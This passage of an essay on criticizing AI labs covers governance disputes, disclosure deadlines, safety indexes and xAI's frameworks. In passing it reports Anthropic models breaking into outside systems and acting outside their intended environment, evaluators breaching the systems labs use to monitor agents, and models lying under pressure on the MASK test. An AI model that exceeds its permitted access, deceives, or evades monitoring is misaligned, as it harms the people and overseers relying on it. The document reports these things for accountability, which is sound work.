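As a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, Helen Toner had much more influence over a lab than any evaluator. Her former employer, Open Philanthropy, had first gained a seat on the board through an earlier grant. In October 2023 she published *Decoding Intentions* with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, through the Georgetown University research center where she worked. The paper recommends that governments and companies make their promises about AI believable by sending costly signals, meaning actions that they would lose something by taking or by going back on.

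A few pages of the paper compare OpenAI with Anthropic. The paper credits OpenAI with publishing a frank account of GPT-4's risks, but argues that the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed this signal by pushing competitors to hurry. Anthropic had held back its model Claude until another company released something similar. The paper says this showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused.

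Altman complained to Toner about the paper. The New York Times reported that he then emailed colleagues that he had reprimanded her and that the paper could harm OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. According to The New Yorker, he approached other directors one at a time about replacing her, and some felt he had misrepresented the others' views. Toner defended the paper but apologized to the board for not foreseeing how people would read it.

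On 17 November the board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner gave up her seat as part of the settlement.

Toner lost her seat because the board lost the struggle over the company a few weeks after the dispute about her paper. The idea that the paper itself led to her removal doesn't fit the evidence very well, and neither does the idea that the board fired Altman to protect her. Toner has said that the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him when the dispute began. She listed other complaints, including that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and also a director, later testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, drawing mostly on material from another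 executive. If Toner is right that Altman lied to other directors about her, the dispute gave the board one more reason to distrust him.

Altman has since said that he should have handled the disagreement with more grace and care. A law firm's review for OpenAI found that the board fired him because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety.

The episode, provoked by a few paragraphs in an academic paper, is still the best-documented case of a lab's leader trying to take away a critic's access. But Toner's position was unusual. Regulators and journalists may treat a director's opinion of her own company as inside information, and many boards would expect her to raise the matter with them first. An evaluator that publishes a finding as agreed does not break any such expectation.

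### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Because of a contract, Epoch did not mention in its announcement that OpenAI had paid for the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed the funding at the same time, in a revised version of its paper.

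Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role or its access to most of the problems and solutions. Some said they might not have contributed if they had known. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

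Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set OpenAI had not seen. There is no good evidence that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had tested a different version, probably with more computing power. The late disclosure still made people doubt a result that may have been sound. The doubt arose because Epoch had accepted a condition that kept readers from judging its work properly. Fear of retaliation was not the cause, since Epoch had not criticized OpenAI.

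### What happened to stock analysts

A few cases involving famous people and organizations can't show how often companies retaliate. Finance offers better data, because many analysts follow the same company and publicly rate its shares. Analysts often complain that managers stop talking to them after a bad rating.

Chen and Matsumoto (2006) tested this complaint in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*. They could not observe private conversations, so they compared the accuracy of analysts' earnings forecasts. If managers give more information to analysts who praise the company, those analysts' forecasts should become more accurate than those of other analysts covering it. Chen and Matsumoto found this difference in the years before Regulation Fair Disclosure, an American rule from 2000 that stopped companies from giving important information to favored analysts first. The difference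 disappeared after the rule took effect.

Managers choose which analysts may ask questions on earnings conference calls, and outsiders could still observe who asked them after the rule. In *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, Mayew (2008) found that analysts with more favorable ratings were more likely to ask a question. Analysts who downgraded the company tended to become less likely to ask one, but the most prestigious were less affected. Transcripts don't show who was waiting to speak, so some of the critical analysts may not have tried to ask anything.

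Both findings suggest that the fear of losing access is reasonable when managers lose little by favoring their friends. They also suggest that METR's experience may be a poor guide for a new evaluator, since METR is like a prestigious analyst. A rule that entitled all qualified evaluators to the same basic information might help the less famous ones most.

The comparison with stock analysts fails in some important ways. A company covered by twenty analysts can cut one off without attracting much attention, but a lab with four evaluators would have to explain why one had left. An analyst's bad rating can lower the share price the same day, which gives managers a stronger motive to retaliate than most safety reviews do. An analyst who is cut off can still forecast earnings from published accounts and check the forecast against the next results, whereas an evaluator without access may never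 learn whether its warning was correct.

### Whether the loss outweighs the gain

The evidence supports the first step of the argument for restraint quite well. The second step is sometimes true, and the risk seems larger for critics who are less prominent or hold a position of trust inside the company. The third step is the weakest. An evaluator that never publishes anything unwelcome still has private influence, but the public gets little from its access. The public may even be worse off, since people tend to assume an evaluator would warn them if something were badly wrong.

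Critics who decide case by case whether to speak out may never do so. Access is worth more when a lab's models are more dangerous, so the reason to protect it grows along with the reason to speak out. It is probably sensible to overlook a minor fault so as to keep working on a serious one. But a critic who has reasoned this way for years could easily use the same argument to stay silent about the serious fault.

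The argument also doesn't apply to everyone who uses it. Von Arx and Mowshowitz could criticize OpenAI's program without putting any evaluator's work at risk.

### Questions for anyone offered access

Contracts signed years ago may bind former employees, but someone offered access can still negotiate or refuse. It helps to first write down what the access could reveal that public documents do not, and what evidence would settle the matter. A reviewer who wants to know whether staff ignored a warning needs to read messages and interview people. If the lab offers only its own risk report, as Anthropic did for METR's October review, the reviewer can judge the company's reasoning but not much of its conduct.

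A useful agreement would let the evaluator publish its conclusions, say who paid, list the requests that the lab refused, and disclose whether redactions affected the result. Everything else can be kept strictly secret, as when METR refers to some unreleased models only by codename, even internally. But Transluce will learn about at least one internal OpenAI model and be unable to publish any results about it, and a lab's newest risks are likely to appear in its internal models.

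It also matters who decides when the two sides disagree. Under Anthropic's terms, Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into a protected category. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than arguing with the team under review, but the appeal stays within OpenAI's own governance. An independent panel like the one Nathan and Weatherall proposed for drug trials would be more convincing, if it could read the disputed passage.

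The evaluator should decide in advance what would make it leave. Good reasons might be that the lab suppresses a conclusion about a serious danger, forbids any mention of redactions that changed the result, or cuts back access after an unfavorable finding. The evaluator should tell its board or a trusted outsider these conditions so that it can't quietly loosen them later. It also needs the right to announce that it has left and explain why, because otherwise the public may believe that someone independent is still watching the lab.

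## Choosing between private feedback and public criticism

Most critics have no agreement with a lab about where to send findings. They can email someone at the company, publish the finding, or share it privately first and publish it later.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organization that is getting worse. People can leave, as customers do when they switch brands, which he called exit, or complain in the hope that things will improve, which he called voice. Hirschman argued that voice works better when the organization believes the person might leave. Jacob Coxon used both when he resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, while Evan Hubinger, who agreed with him and stayed, used only voice. An outside critic who does not work for a lab, fund it or buy from it has nothing to withdraw, so their closest equivalent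 to a threat of exit is the ability to publish.

### What each channel can do

Private feedback can include confidential facts. When METR's staff broke into the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, they could tell the engineers exactly how they did it. Publishing those details would have been reckless. Private feedback also lets a company fix a problem without publicly admitting it had one. And if the critic is wrong, the company can say so before publication. METR showed Anthropic its October review before publishing it, and Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some of its wording as a result.

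Private feedback is weak because the company can ignore it without consequences. The person who receives it may agree with all of it but have no authority to act on it.

Public criticism reaches regulators, journalists, customers and the lab's staff, most of whom would never have seen a private email. It also leaves a dated record, so if the problem causes harm later, the lab can't plausibly claim that nobody had noticed. It can work quickly. In 2024, OpenAI changed its exit contracts within about a week of press reports about them. But a public critic can use only facts that are safe and lawful to disclose. Also, a manager who might have fixed a problem quietly may instead defend the lab's conduct in public and then find it hard to back down.

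### Deadline disclosure

Computer security has a method that combines private feedback with public criticism. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the vendor, with enough detail to reproduce it, and names a date for publication. The researcher usually waits to publish until the vendor releases a fix, but publishes anyway if the date arrives without one. CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

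The delay protects users while the vendor works on a repair, and the deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry. Arora, Telang and Xu modeled this trade-off in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In their model, a vendor left to itself tends to release repairs later than is best for society, because its users bear much of the harm from waiting. A planner acting for the public would therefore shorten the protected period. Giving the vendor more time also does not always produce a better repair.

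In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to study the effect of disclosure. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet repaired a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, if disclosure raised a vendor's chance of releasing a repair from 1% to 2.5% a day, the time it would take to have an even chance of finishing would fall from about ten weeks to about four.

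Vendors also moved faster on severe flaws and on flaws that CERT/CC had disclosed. The second result suggests that vendors consider who discloses a flaw, so an AI safety critic without much of a reputation might do better by reporting through an established evaluator or a government institute.

The estimated effect is probably weaker for AI labs. Publishing a software flaw alerts attackers to it, which puts the vendor's customers at greater risk until the vendor fixes it, whereas publishing a gap in a safety report mainly embarrasses the lab. A vendor also has trouble denying a flaw that anyone can reproduce, but a lab can argue for months about whether its tests were adequate.

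The method suits specific failings that an outsider can check and the company can fix within weeks, such as a wrong number in a safety report, a test that the lab promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) but did not run, or a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. If no fix exists for such a trick and the model could help someone make a weapon, the critic may have to withhold the details even after the deadline.

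Giving a lab private notice before criticizing it publicly works badly when the objection is to building more powerful models, because a strategy the critic thinks is wrong can't be patched like a software flaw. It also works badly for past misconduct, since advance notice may give the company time to prepare its denial or find out who talked. Other matters are settled before any reasonable deadline would pass. If a critic gave a lab 90 days' notice of objections to its lobbying, the vote could easily be over by the time the criticism was published.

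### Zach Stein-Perlman's requests to Anthropic

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch, a website that rated the labs' safety practices. In the summer of 2024 he published a list called *Asks for Anthropic*. He thought Anthropic was the best frontier lab on safety, and he addressed the list to it because it was "most likely to listen". Two weeks earlier he had sent nearly the whole list privately to Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic employee.

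The list contains 19 requests. Stein-Perlman marked one as done, a program that pays people to report problems with Anthropic's models. The table scores the other 18 based on what Anthropic has made public since. Those scores are judgements, and another reader could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Outcome by late 2026 | Number | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 4 | Let outside evaluators test models and publish their findings; make safety cases and share them; start the reporting program; clarify its security commitments |
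| Partly met | 7 | Strengthen or clarify the safeguards for more dangerous models; support good policy; improve security; disclose more about security; end non-disparagement agreements; publish detailed risk assessments; encourage staff to speak publicly |
| Unmet | 1 | Publish each model's size and training compute |
| Too vague, out of date or poorly documented to score | 7 | Show that the Long-Term Benefit Trust is effective; avoid overselling research on models' inner workings; explain two points in an old version of the RSP; explain what became of an old policy against advancing the frontier; give outside researchers deeper access; describe the worst plausible outcome and its likelihood; improve tests for dangerous capabilities |

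A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Anthropic's risk reports contain such arguments, and METR has reviewed several of them. The request about evaluators counts as met because of the terms METR has used since October 2026. METR's older terms would have met it only partly.

Anthropic has met or partly met 11 of the 12 requests that can be scored, but Stein-Perlman's list may have had little influence on this. Anthropic had promised the reporting program more than a year before he asked for it. He expected the company to clarify its security commitments anyway, in an update it was already preparing. METR got its new publishing rights two years later, after Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems and politicians had started asking questions.

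The list also can't show whether private feedback or public criticism works better, because almost everything on it was raised both ways. There is no similar list of unsent requests to show how much Anthropic would have changed on its own. To compare private and public requests, a critic could take 20 of similar difficulty, publish ten chosen at random, send the other ten privately, and ask someone else to score them all a year later.

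Hatfield-Dodds replied publicly that many of the requests were impossible to carry out, partly because research on safety cases was less than a year old and no auditors or audit standards existed yet. He asked how a lab should choose among dozens of would-be auditors, what access it should give them, and who should decide what they could say. He thought telling a lab to do more of something was not very useful, because its staff had usually considered the question and judged the current amount to be the best trade-off.

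This is a fair complaint about vague requests but a less convincing reason not to make them. Some of what did not exist in 2024 existed by 2026, and outsiders can use an early request to tell a company what they will expect once it becomes possible.

Hatfield-Dodds also described how public discussion burdens a lab's employees. He ran even his comments past several colleagues, and said a loud minority made the AI safety community "by far the most hostile and least charitable environment" he spent time in. One commenter replied that Anthropic's plans were hard to defend because they made little sense. If Hatfield-Dodds is right about his colleagues, harsh public criticism may make them less willing to explain themselves, and outsiders would then know less about the company.

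Two and a half days after posting the list, Stein-Perlman added a note saying that he still thought the requests were fine, but that sharing and publishing them was "a poor use of everyone's attention".

### Anthropic's draft bill

People can give a lab private feedback only on plans they know about. In 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of congressional offices a draft federal bill on AI safety. The public, including most of the advocates who later attacked the bill, first saw the text when Politico published it on 16 October.

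*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

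Labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members had introduced in July. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that evaluators would need no license, and predicted that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, to whom Dario Amodei replied at length that month, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

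Anthropic first defended the bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and that the company had been promoting the same ideas since June. By 20 October, Anthropic had conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

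Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, gave the fullest reply. He said the draft put a published framework into legislative language because policymakers had wanted to see how that would look, and that it left out some things the company hoped would become law. The new wording would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He defended giving courts a role in blocking models, saying it would guard against abuse. He said the thresholds for harm came from California law, but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them.

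In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced the reply and rejected most of it. Cimino had compared the court procedure to emergency powers over workplace safety and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz objected that mistakes with frontier AI might be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court later. He also thought a draft shared with Congress shows what a company would accept, even if the company would prefer something stronger.

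In December, Amodei said that he had not read the text himself, that his team had gone beyond its intended task, and that the language on state laws was too broad, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He added that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

The timing makes it very likely that public criticism caused the promised rewrite. Anthropic had kept the draft confidential, defended it when it leaked, and conceded one point within four days. On blocking models, it offered only to keep talking. Someone in a congressional office may have raised the same objections earlier, and the public cannot know whether Anthropic listened. But the advocates who knew the subject best could not have warned the company privately before the leak, because they had not seen the draft.

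### The letter to Congress

Publicity got less information out of Anthropic. On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and dozens of other members of Congress wrote to the company about the three break-ins by its models that it had disclosed in July. They asked for the logs, among other things. They sent OpenAI a similar letter about the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic answered without releasing the logs. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) called the reply insufficient. The questions Anthropic left unanswered included how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its intended environment. Anthropic had also assured Congress that the safeguards on its released models "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". In his follow-up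 letter, Casar (2026) wrote that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs, and he set a new deadline of 15 September.

On 9 September, a week after Casar's follow-up, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident. The assurance in its letter had covered only the other three. Anthropic had found the transcripts in August, but it is unclear whether it knew about the incident when it answered Congress.

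By then METR had negotiated much of what Casar could not get. When Anthropic announced the fourth incident, it also announced an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR would see transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. A company may well be more willing to show its logs to an evaluator that will keep them confidential than to politicians who want to publish them.

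However, the two channels probably helped each other. Anthropic had less reason to invite an investigation before the incidents became public and members of Congress started writing letters. Casar's deadline was also weaker than a security researcher's. A researcher can publish the flaw if a software vendor misses the deadline, but Casar did not have the evidence he was demanding, so if Anthropic missed his deadline, he could only report that it had not answered.

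### What outsiders cannot count

The results of private feedback and public criticism are hard to compare because outsiders can find most public criticisms and check what happened next, but they usually can't do this for private feedback. When a company fixes a problem after private feedback, usually nobody announces why, and when the feedback fails, the critic often stays silent to protect the relationship.

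Suppose critics send a lab 20 private complaints and it acts on 12, while other critics publish 20 complaints and it acts on five. Private feedback has done better, but an outsider can see only the five public successes. If the lab then mentions six of the private complaints it acted on and none of those it ignored, the outsider may conclude that private feedback always works. Outsiders can also credit public criticism for a change that the lab had already agreed to privately before anyone demanded it in public.

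Lab employees sometimes ask for trust based on things outsiders can't see. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's list had criticized Anthropic several times and was told that its conduct "wouldn't seem so bad if you knew what was happening behind the scenes". The commenter accepted that this might be true but had no way to check. Another wrote that such replies had led them to lose faith in companies governing themselves and look to governments instead.

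Deadline disclosure largely avoids the problem, because most private reports eventually become public. Project Zero could therefore report in 2022 that vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws it had sent them under its 90-day policy over three years. In 2025 it also began naming the affected vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. AI safety groups could similarly log each private complaint with its date, then publish once a year how many they sent to each lab and how many led to a change. This would reveal no secrets as long as the totals were large enough to hide individual cases.

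### A sequence for choosing

A critic should first consider how urgent the problem is. If people could be seriously hurt within days, the critic should tell whoever can stop the harm, which may mean the company and a regulator at the same time. Publishing makes sense if it would help people protect themselves, or if neither the company nor the regulator acts. An upcoming vote or product launch can also leave too little time for private discussion. Waiting weeks for a private answer about the draft bill would have been a mistake, because a version was already in congressional offices.

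If there is time, the critic needs to separate confidential evidence from public evidence. Criticism that rests entirely on public documents can be made privately or publicly. If some of the evidence is confidential, the critic may be able to publish a conclusion that the public evidence supports and share the rest privately. If the conclusion depends on confidential evidence, the critic can take it only to the company or to someone entitled to hear it, such as a regulator or an evaluator with access. A critic should get legal advice before publishing anything covered by a contract, and should leave out technical details that would help an attacker.

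How much advance notice a lab deserves then depends on how it has responded to criticism in the past. A lab that has promptly corrected similar errors deserves a private message and a reasonable deadline. For a factual mistake in a safety report, the two weeks that Stein-Perlman gave Anthropic seems about right, while a technical flaw may need the 90 days that Project Zero allows. The message should state the finding, the requested change and the publication date, and should go to someone with the authority to act. If the lab has ignored earlier messages or used the time to prepare a public attack on the critic, a day or two to check the facts is enough.

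When the deadline arrives, the critic should publish even if the lab has fixed the problem, though a short note crediting the lab may then be enough. If the lab asks for more time, it should have to show progress and accept a new deadline. A critic who keeps extending the deadline has in practice chosen private feedback, and the lab will expect the same next time.

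## Choosing which company to criticize

Several labs often share a fault, and a critic with limited time may be able to press only one of them. Two obvious rules for choosing a company usually lead to different choices.

One rule is to press the company most likely to respond, because its improvements help directly and may raise the standard for the others. Zach Stein-Perlman followed this rule when he addressed his list of requests to Anthropic. The other rule is to press the company with the worst practices, because it poses the greatest danger. The research nonprofit FAR.AI takes this view in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), arguing that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model.

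The second rule is most convincing when the danger is misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon can choose whichever model refuses least, so better safeguards at the most careful lab do little to stop them. But if the danger is that a developer loses control of a model, the most capable models matter most, and the companies that build them may not have the worst practices.

### A hypothetical choice

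Suppose a critic has time for one campaign. Company A would respond with probability 0.4, and its response would remove 2 units of risk. Company B has worse practices, so a response from B would remove 10 units, but the probability is only 0.05. The expected gains are:

A: 0.4 × 2 = 0.8

B: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

A is the better target, but B becomes the better target if its probability of responding rises above 8% (0.8 ÷ 10). The choice therefore depends on whether B's chance is 5% or 9%, and nobody can estimate such chances that precisely.

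Now add imitation. If A changes, suppose there is a one in four chance that B copies it and removes 2 units of its own risk. The gain from pressing A rises to:

0.8 + (0.4 × 0.25 × 2) = 1.0

B would then need a probability above 0.10. But A might also react to criticism by publishing less, which would make its later mistakes harder to find. If there is a 20% chance of this and it would cost 3 units, the gain from pressing A falls to:

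1.0 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.4

B is now the better target, even though its chance of responding is still only 5%. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that the side effects of criticizing A can matter more than the direct result.

Amer and Bonardi, who study how companies respond to activism, offer some support for the imitation term. They write that firms whose reputations are at serious risk tend to address activists' complaints, and that activism should change an industry more if companies regulate themselves in advance to avoid being attacked. On this view, a campaign against A could change B's behavior even if A refuses to change.

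Criticism could plausibly lead labs to publish less, though this effect is unmeasured. A lab that publishes a detailed risk report gives critics far more material than a lab that publishes nothing. Critics can reduce this penalty for openness by naming, in the same piece, the companies that released nothing comparable.

The calculation also leaves out everyone except the two companies. B may ignore a criticism that persuades a legislator, who can then force B to change. Criticizing an unresponsive company makes more sense when a regulator or a large customer is listening.

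### Whether well-regarded companies attract more activism

Activists targeting other industries seem to have favored reputable companies. *Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) used data on boycotts in the United States from 1990 to 2005 to test whether a good reputation protects a company, because people forgive its occasional lapses, or is a liability, because it attracts activists.

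King and McDonnell found that companies with better reputations were more likely to face a boycott, as were companies that had made more announcements about their social responsibility in the preceding six months. They suggest that a company that presents itself as responsible creates expectations, so people notice more when it fails to meet them, and that activists get more publicity by attacking a well-known company.

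Sharon Gilad reviewed an earlier version of the study for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work. She was not surprised that reputation attracted boycotts. Reputation mostly reflects commercial success, and social movements look for visible targets. The result for announcements troubled her more, since it suggests that irresponsible companies escape pressure to improve. But she noted that announcements may be a poor guide to conduct, in which case activists may have recognized this. Some companies may also have made more announcements because they expected a boycott.

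Among AI labs, Anthropic is the obvious target because of its reputation for safety. But the finding about boycotts may not apply here, because boycotts depend on customers and much criticism of AI labs is aimed at employees and governments.

A later study suggests that activists use both targeting rules. In *Taking Aim*, McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) followed activists' dealings with 300 large firms over fifteen years. They argue that activists are more likely to target the firms most receptive or most resistant to past challenges than firms in between. Receptive firms concede more easily, and resistant ones provoke the anger that brings people into a campaign. If critics of AI behave the same way, a lab that neither engages with them nor fights them may get less attention than its conduct deserves.

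### The AI Safety Index

A critic who wants to press the worst company can compare the grades that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gives AI companies about twice a year. The table shows the grades from *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, with scores from the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025). The highest possible score is 4.3.

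| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded |

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, whistleblower protection and plans for controlling future systems. They used public documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies, and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the six areas to get the overall score.

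Small differences in the table mean little. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the gap between xAI and Alibaba Cloud is larger than the disagreement among the experts. One passage in the index gives OpenAI a C+, although OpenAI's score is just below the 2.3 that a C+ represents.

The bigger problem is that companies control most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot easily distinguish poor safety practices from poor disclosure, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A careful company that publishes little can therefore get the same grade as a careless one. Companies can also earn credit for talking about danger. For one indicator, the institute gave its experts a collection of company leaders' public statements about extreme risks, including Elon Musk's warnings, listed under xAI.

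xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh illustrates the difficulty. Its grade for current harms was already an F in December. Its grade for information sharing fell from C to D and its grade for governance from D to F, and it failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition. Some of the fall may reflect worse conduct and some may reflect silence.

Mistral, a French company that came last in the index, told Axios that the method penalizes companies that release their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Mistral's customers can modify its models and add the safety controls they need. The company also argued that letting a few firms decide privately what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models limit that risk.

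Mistral has a point about some indicators. One measures whether a company stops people from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. But customers who can add controls can also remove them, and a company that releases weights can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy, neither of which Mistral had published. Z.ai and DeepSeek also release weights and scored higher, so releasing weights can't alone explain why Mistral came last.

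A similar complaint applies to the grading of Chinese companies. In the *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), the institute conceded that it graded them on norms of self-governance and disclosure that are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. For the 2026 edition, it gave its experts background on Chinese regulation to help address this.

Axios pointed out that several of the experts have strong concerns about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group where Nathan Calvin works. A company that thinks extreme risks are exaggerated could reasonably expect a low grade from these experts, though that doesn't make the grades wrong.

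Critics who test the models directly don't have to rely on what companies disclose. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get around the refusals. A company can't improve its score by publishing a policy. But the tests don't show, for example, whether executives can overrule the safety team, so a critic needs both test results and company disclosures.

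Neither index measures how much danger each company adds. Weak safeguards matter more on a more capable model, but the Future of Life Institute does not adjust its grades for capability. Improvement at the lowest-graded company therefore might not reduce risk the most.

The index contains an argument for pressing the leading companies. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its earlier promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If so, a good example from a leading company might also spread. But in 2025, before Anthropic's retreat in February 2026, OpenAI had already made some of its safeguards conditional on competitors' behavior, so Anthropic may not have been the only influence.

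### xAI and Grok 4

xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, the report in which a lab describes a model's abilities and safety tests. At a summit in Seoul the year before, it had promised this kind of transparency, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Around the time of the release, an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler on X, and xAI apologized.

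Safety researchers at two competitors criticized xAI by name. Al-Sibai quotes their posts in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's missing documentation "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major labs. Dan Hendrycks, who was advising xAI on safety, replied that it was false to say the company had not tested for dangerous capabilities, but he did not give the results.

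xAI published its first system card, the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), about six weeks after releasing Grok 4. The card reports that Grok 4 outperformed human experts on some tests of biology knowledge and that, with new safeguards, it refused almost all harmful requests. xAI published a new risk management framework at about the same time.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, argued that these documents did little to reduce risk. The framework's only numerical limit for the risk of losing control of a model was that the model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. He thought the test had almost nothing to do with whether a model would secretly pursue its own goals. xAI released its next model, Grok Code Fast 1, even though it lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said it expected people to use the model for coding and not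 as a general assistant, but the framework made no such exception. Stein-Perlman also noticed that xAI had removed the UK AI Security Institute's name from the Grok 4 model card without announcing it. When he reposted his criticism a week later, xAI had not replied.

Public criticism may have hastened xAI's first model card, but there are other explanations. European rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and xAI was months late with a framework it had promised in February. xAI (2025) revised the framework in December and said the new version complied with a Californian transparency law, but kept the 50% limit on lying. The case that critics had influence is much weaker here than for Anthropic's draft bill.

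xAI has at least kept publishing. It released cards for Grok 4.1 in November 2025 and Grok 4.20 in April 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) appeared in July and included a test of how well the model can help with AI research. One of the institute's experts had complained that xAI had no such data, in an assessment based on evidence from before that card. However, xAI states that the card's main purpose is to describe the model's capabilities, and it presents a high score on this test as a strength, without naming a level that would be dangerous. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) had a public list of corrections five days after it first appeared.

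So a company that looked unresponsive started publishing safety tests, but its limits on risk remained weak. A critic using the calculation above should estimate the probability and the benefit for the same request. Asking a company like B to publish a card might have a 50% chance of success and remove 1 unit of risk. Asking it to change how it decides whether to release a model might have a 5% chance and remove 10 units. Each request has an expected gain of 0.5 units, but multiplying the first request's chance by the second's benefit would give 5, which is ten times too high.

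The episode also suggests that critics can combine the two rules by pressing responsive companies first, which can create a standard to use later against the rest. Barak and Marks could appeal to an industry custom because other labs already published system cards.

### Criticizing a competitor

Barak wrote that he had not wanted to post about Grok because he worked at a competitor, and that "it's not about competition". His main complaint was that xAI had published no system card. This was true and easy to check, so his motives hardly matter. Marks went further, writing that other labs at least assess safety before release and that xAI does not. He could see that xAI had published nothing, but not whether it had tested anything, so readers had to decide whether to believe Marks, who worked for a rival, or an adviser to xAI.

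Both men were easier on their own employers, at least in the posts that Al-Sibai quotes. Marks, who worked at Anthropic, conceded problems only with the safety evaluations of two competitors, Google and OpenAI. Barak praised other labs for publishing cards but didn't mention that OpenAI, his own employer, had released models before their cards were ready.

If staff at every lab criticized only their rivals, each lab would still get some criticism, but the public would lose what employees know best, which is how their own company behaves. Labs with many safety researchers would also produce more criticism than they received from labs with few. Stein-Perlman reported that xAI had only a few safety staff, so it had fewer people who could criticize other labs in return.

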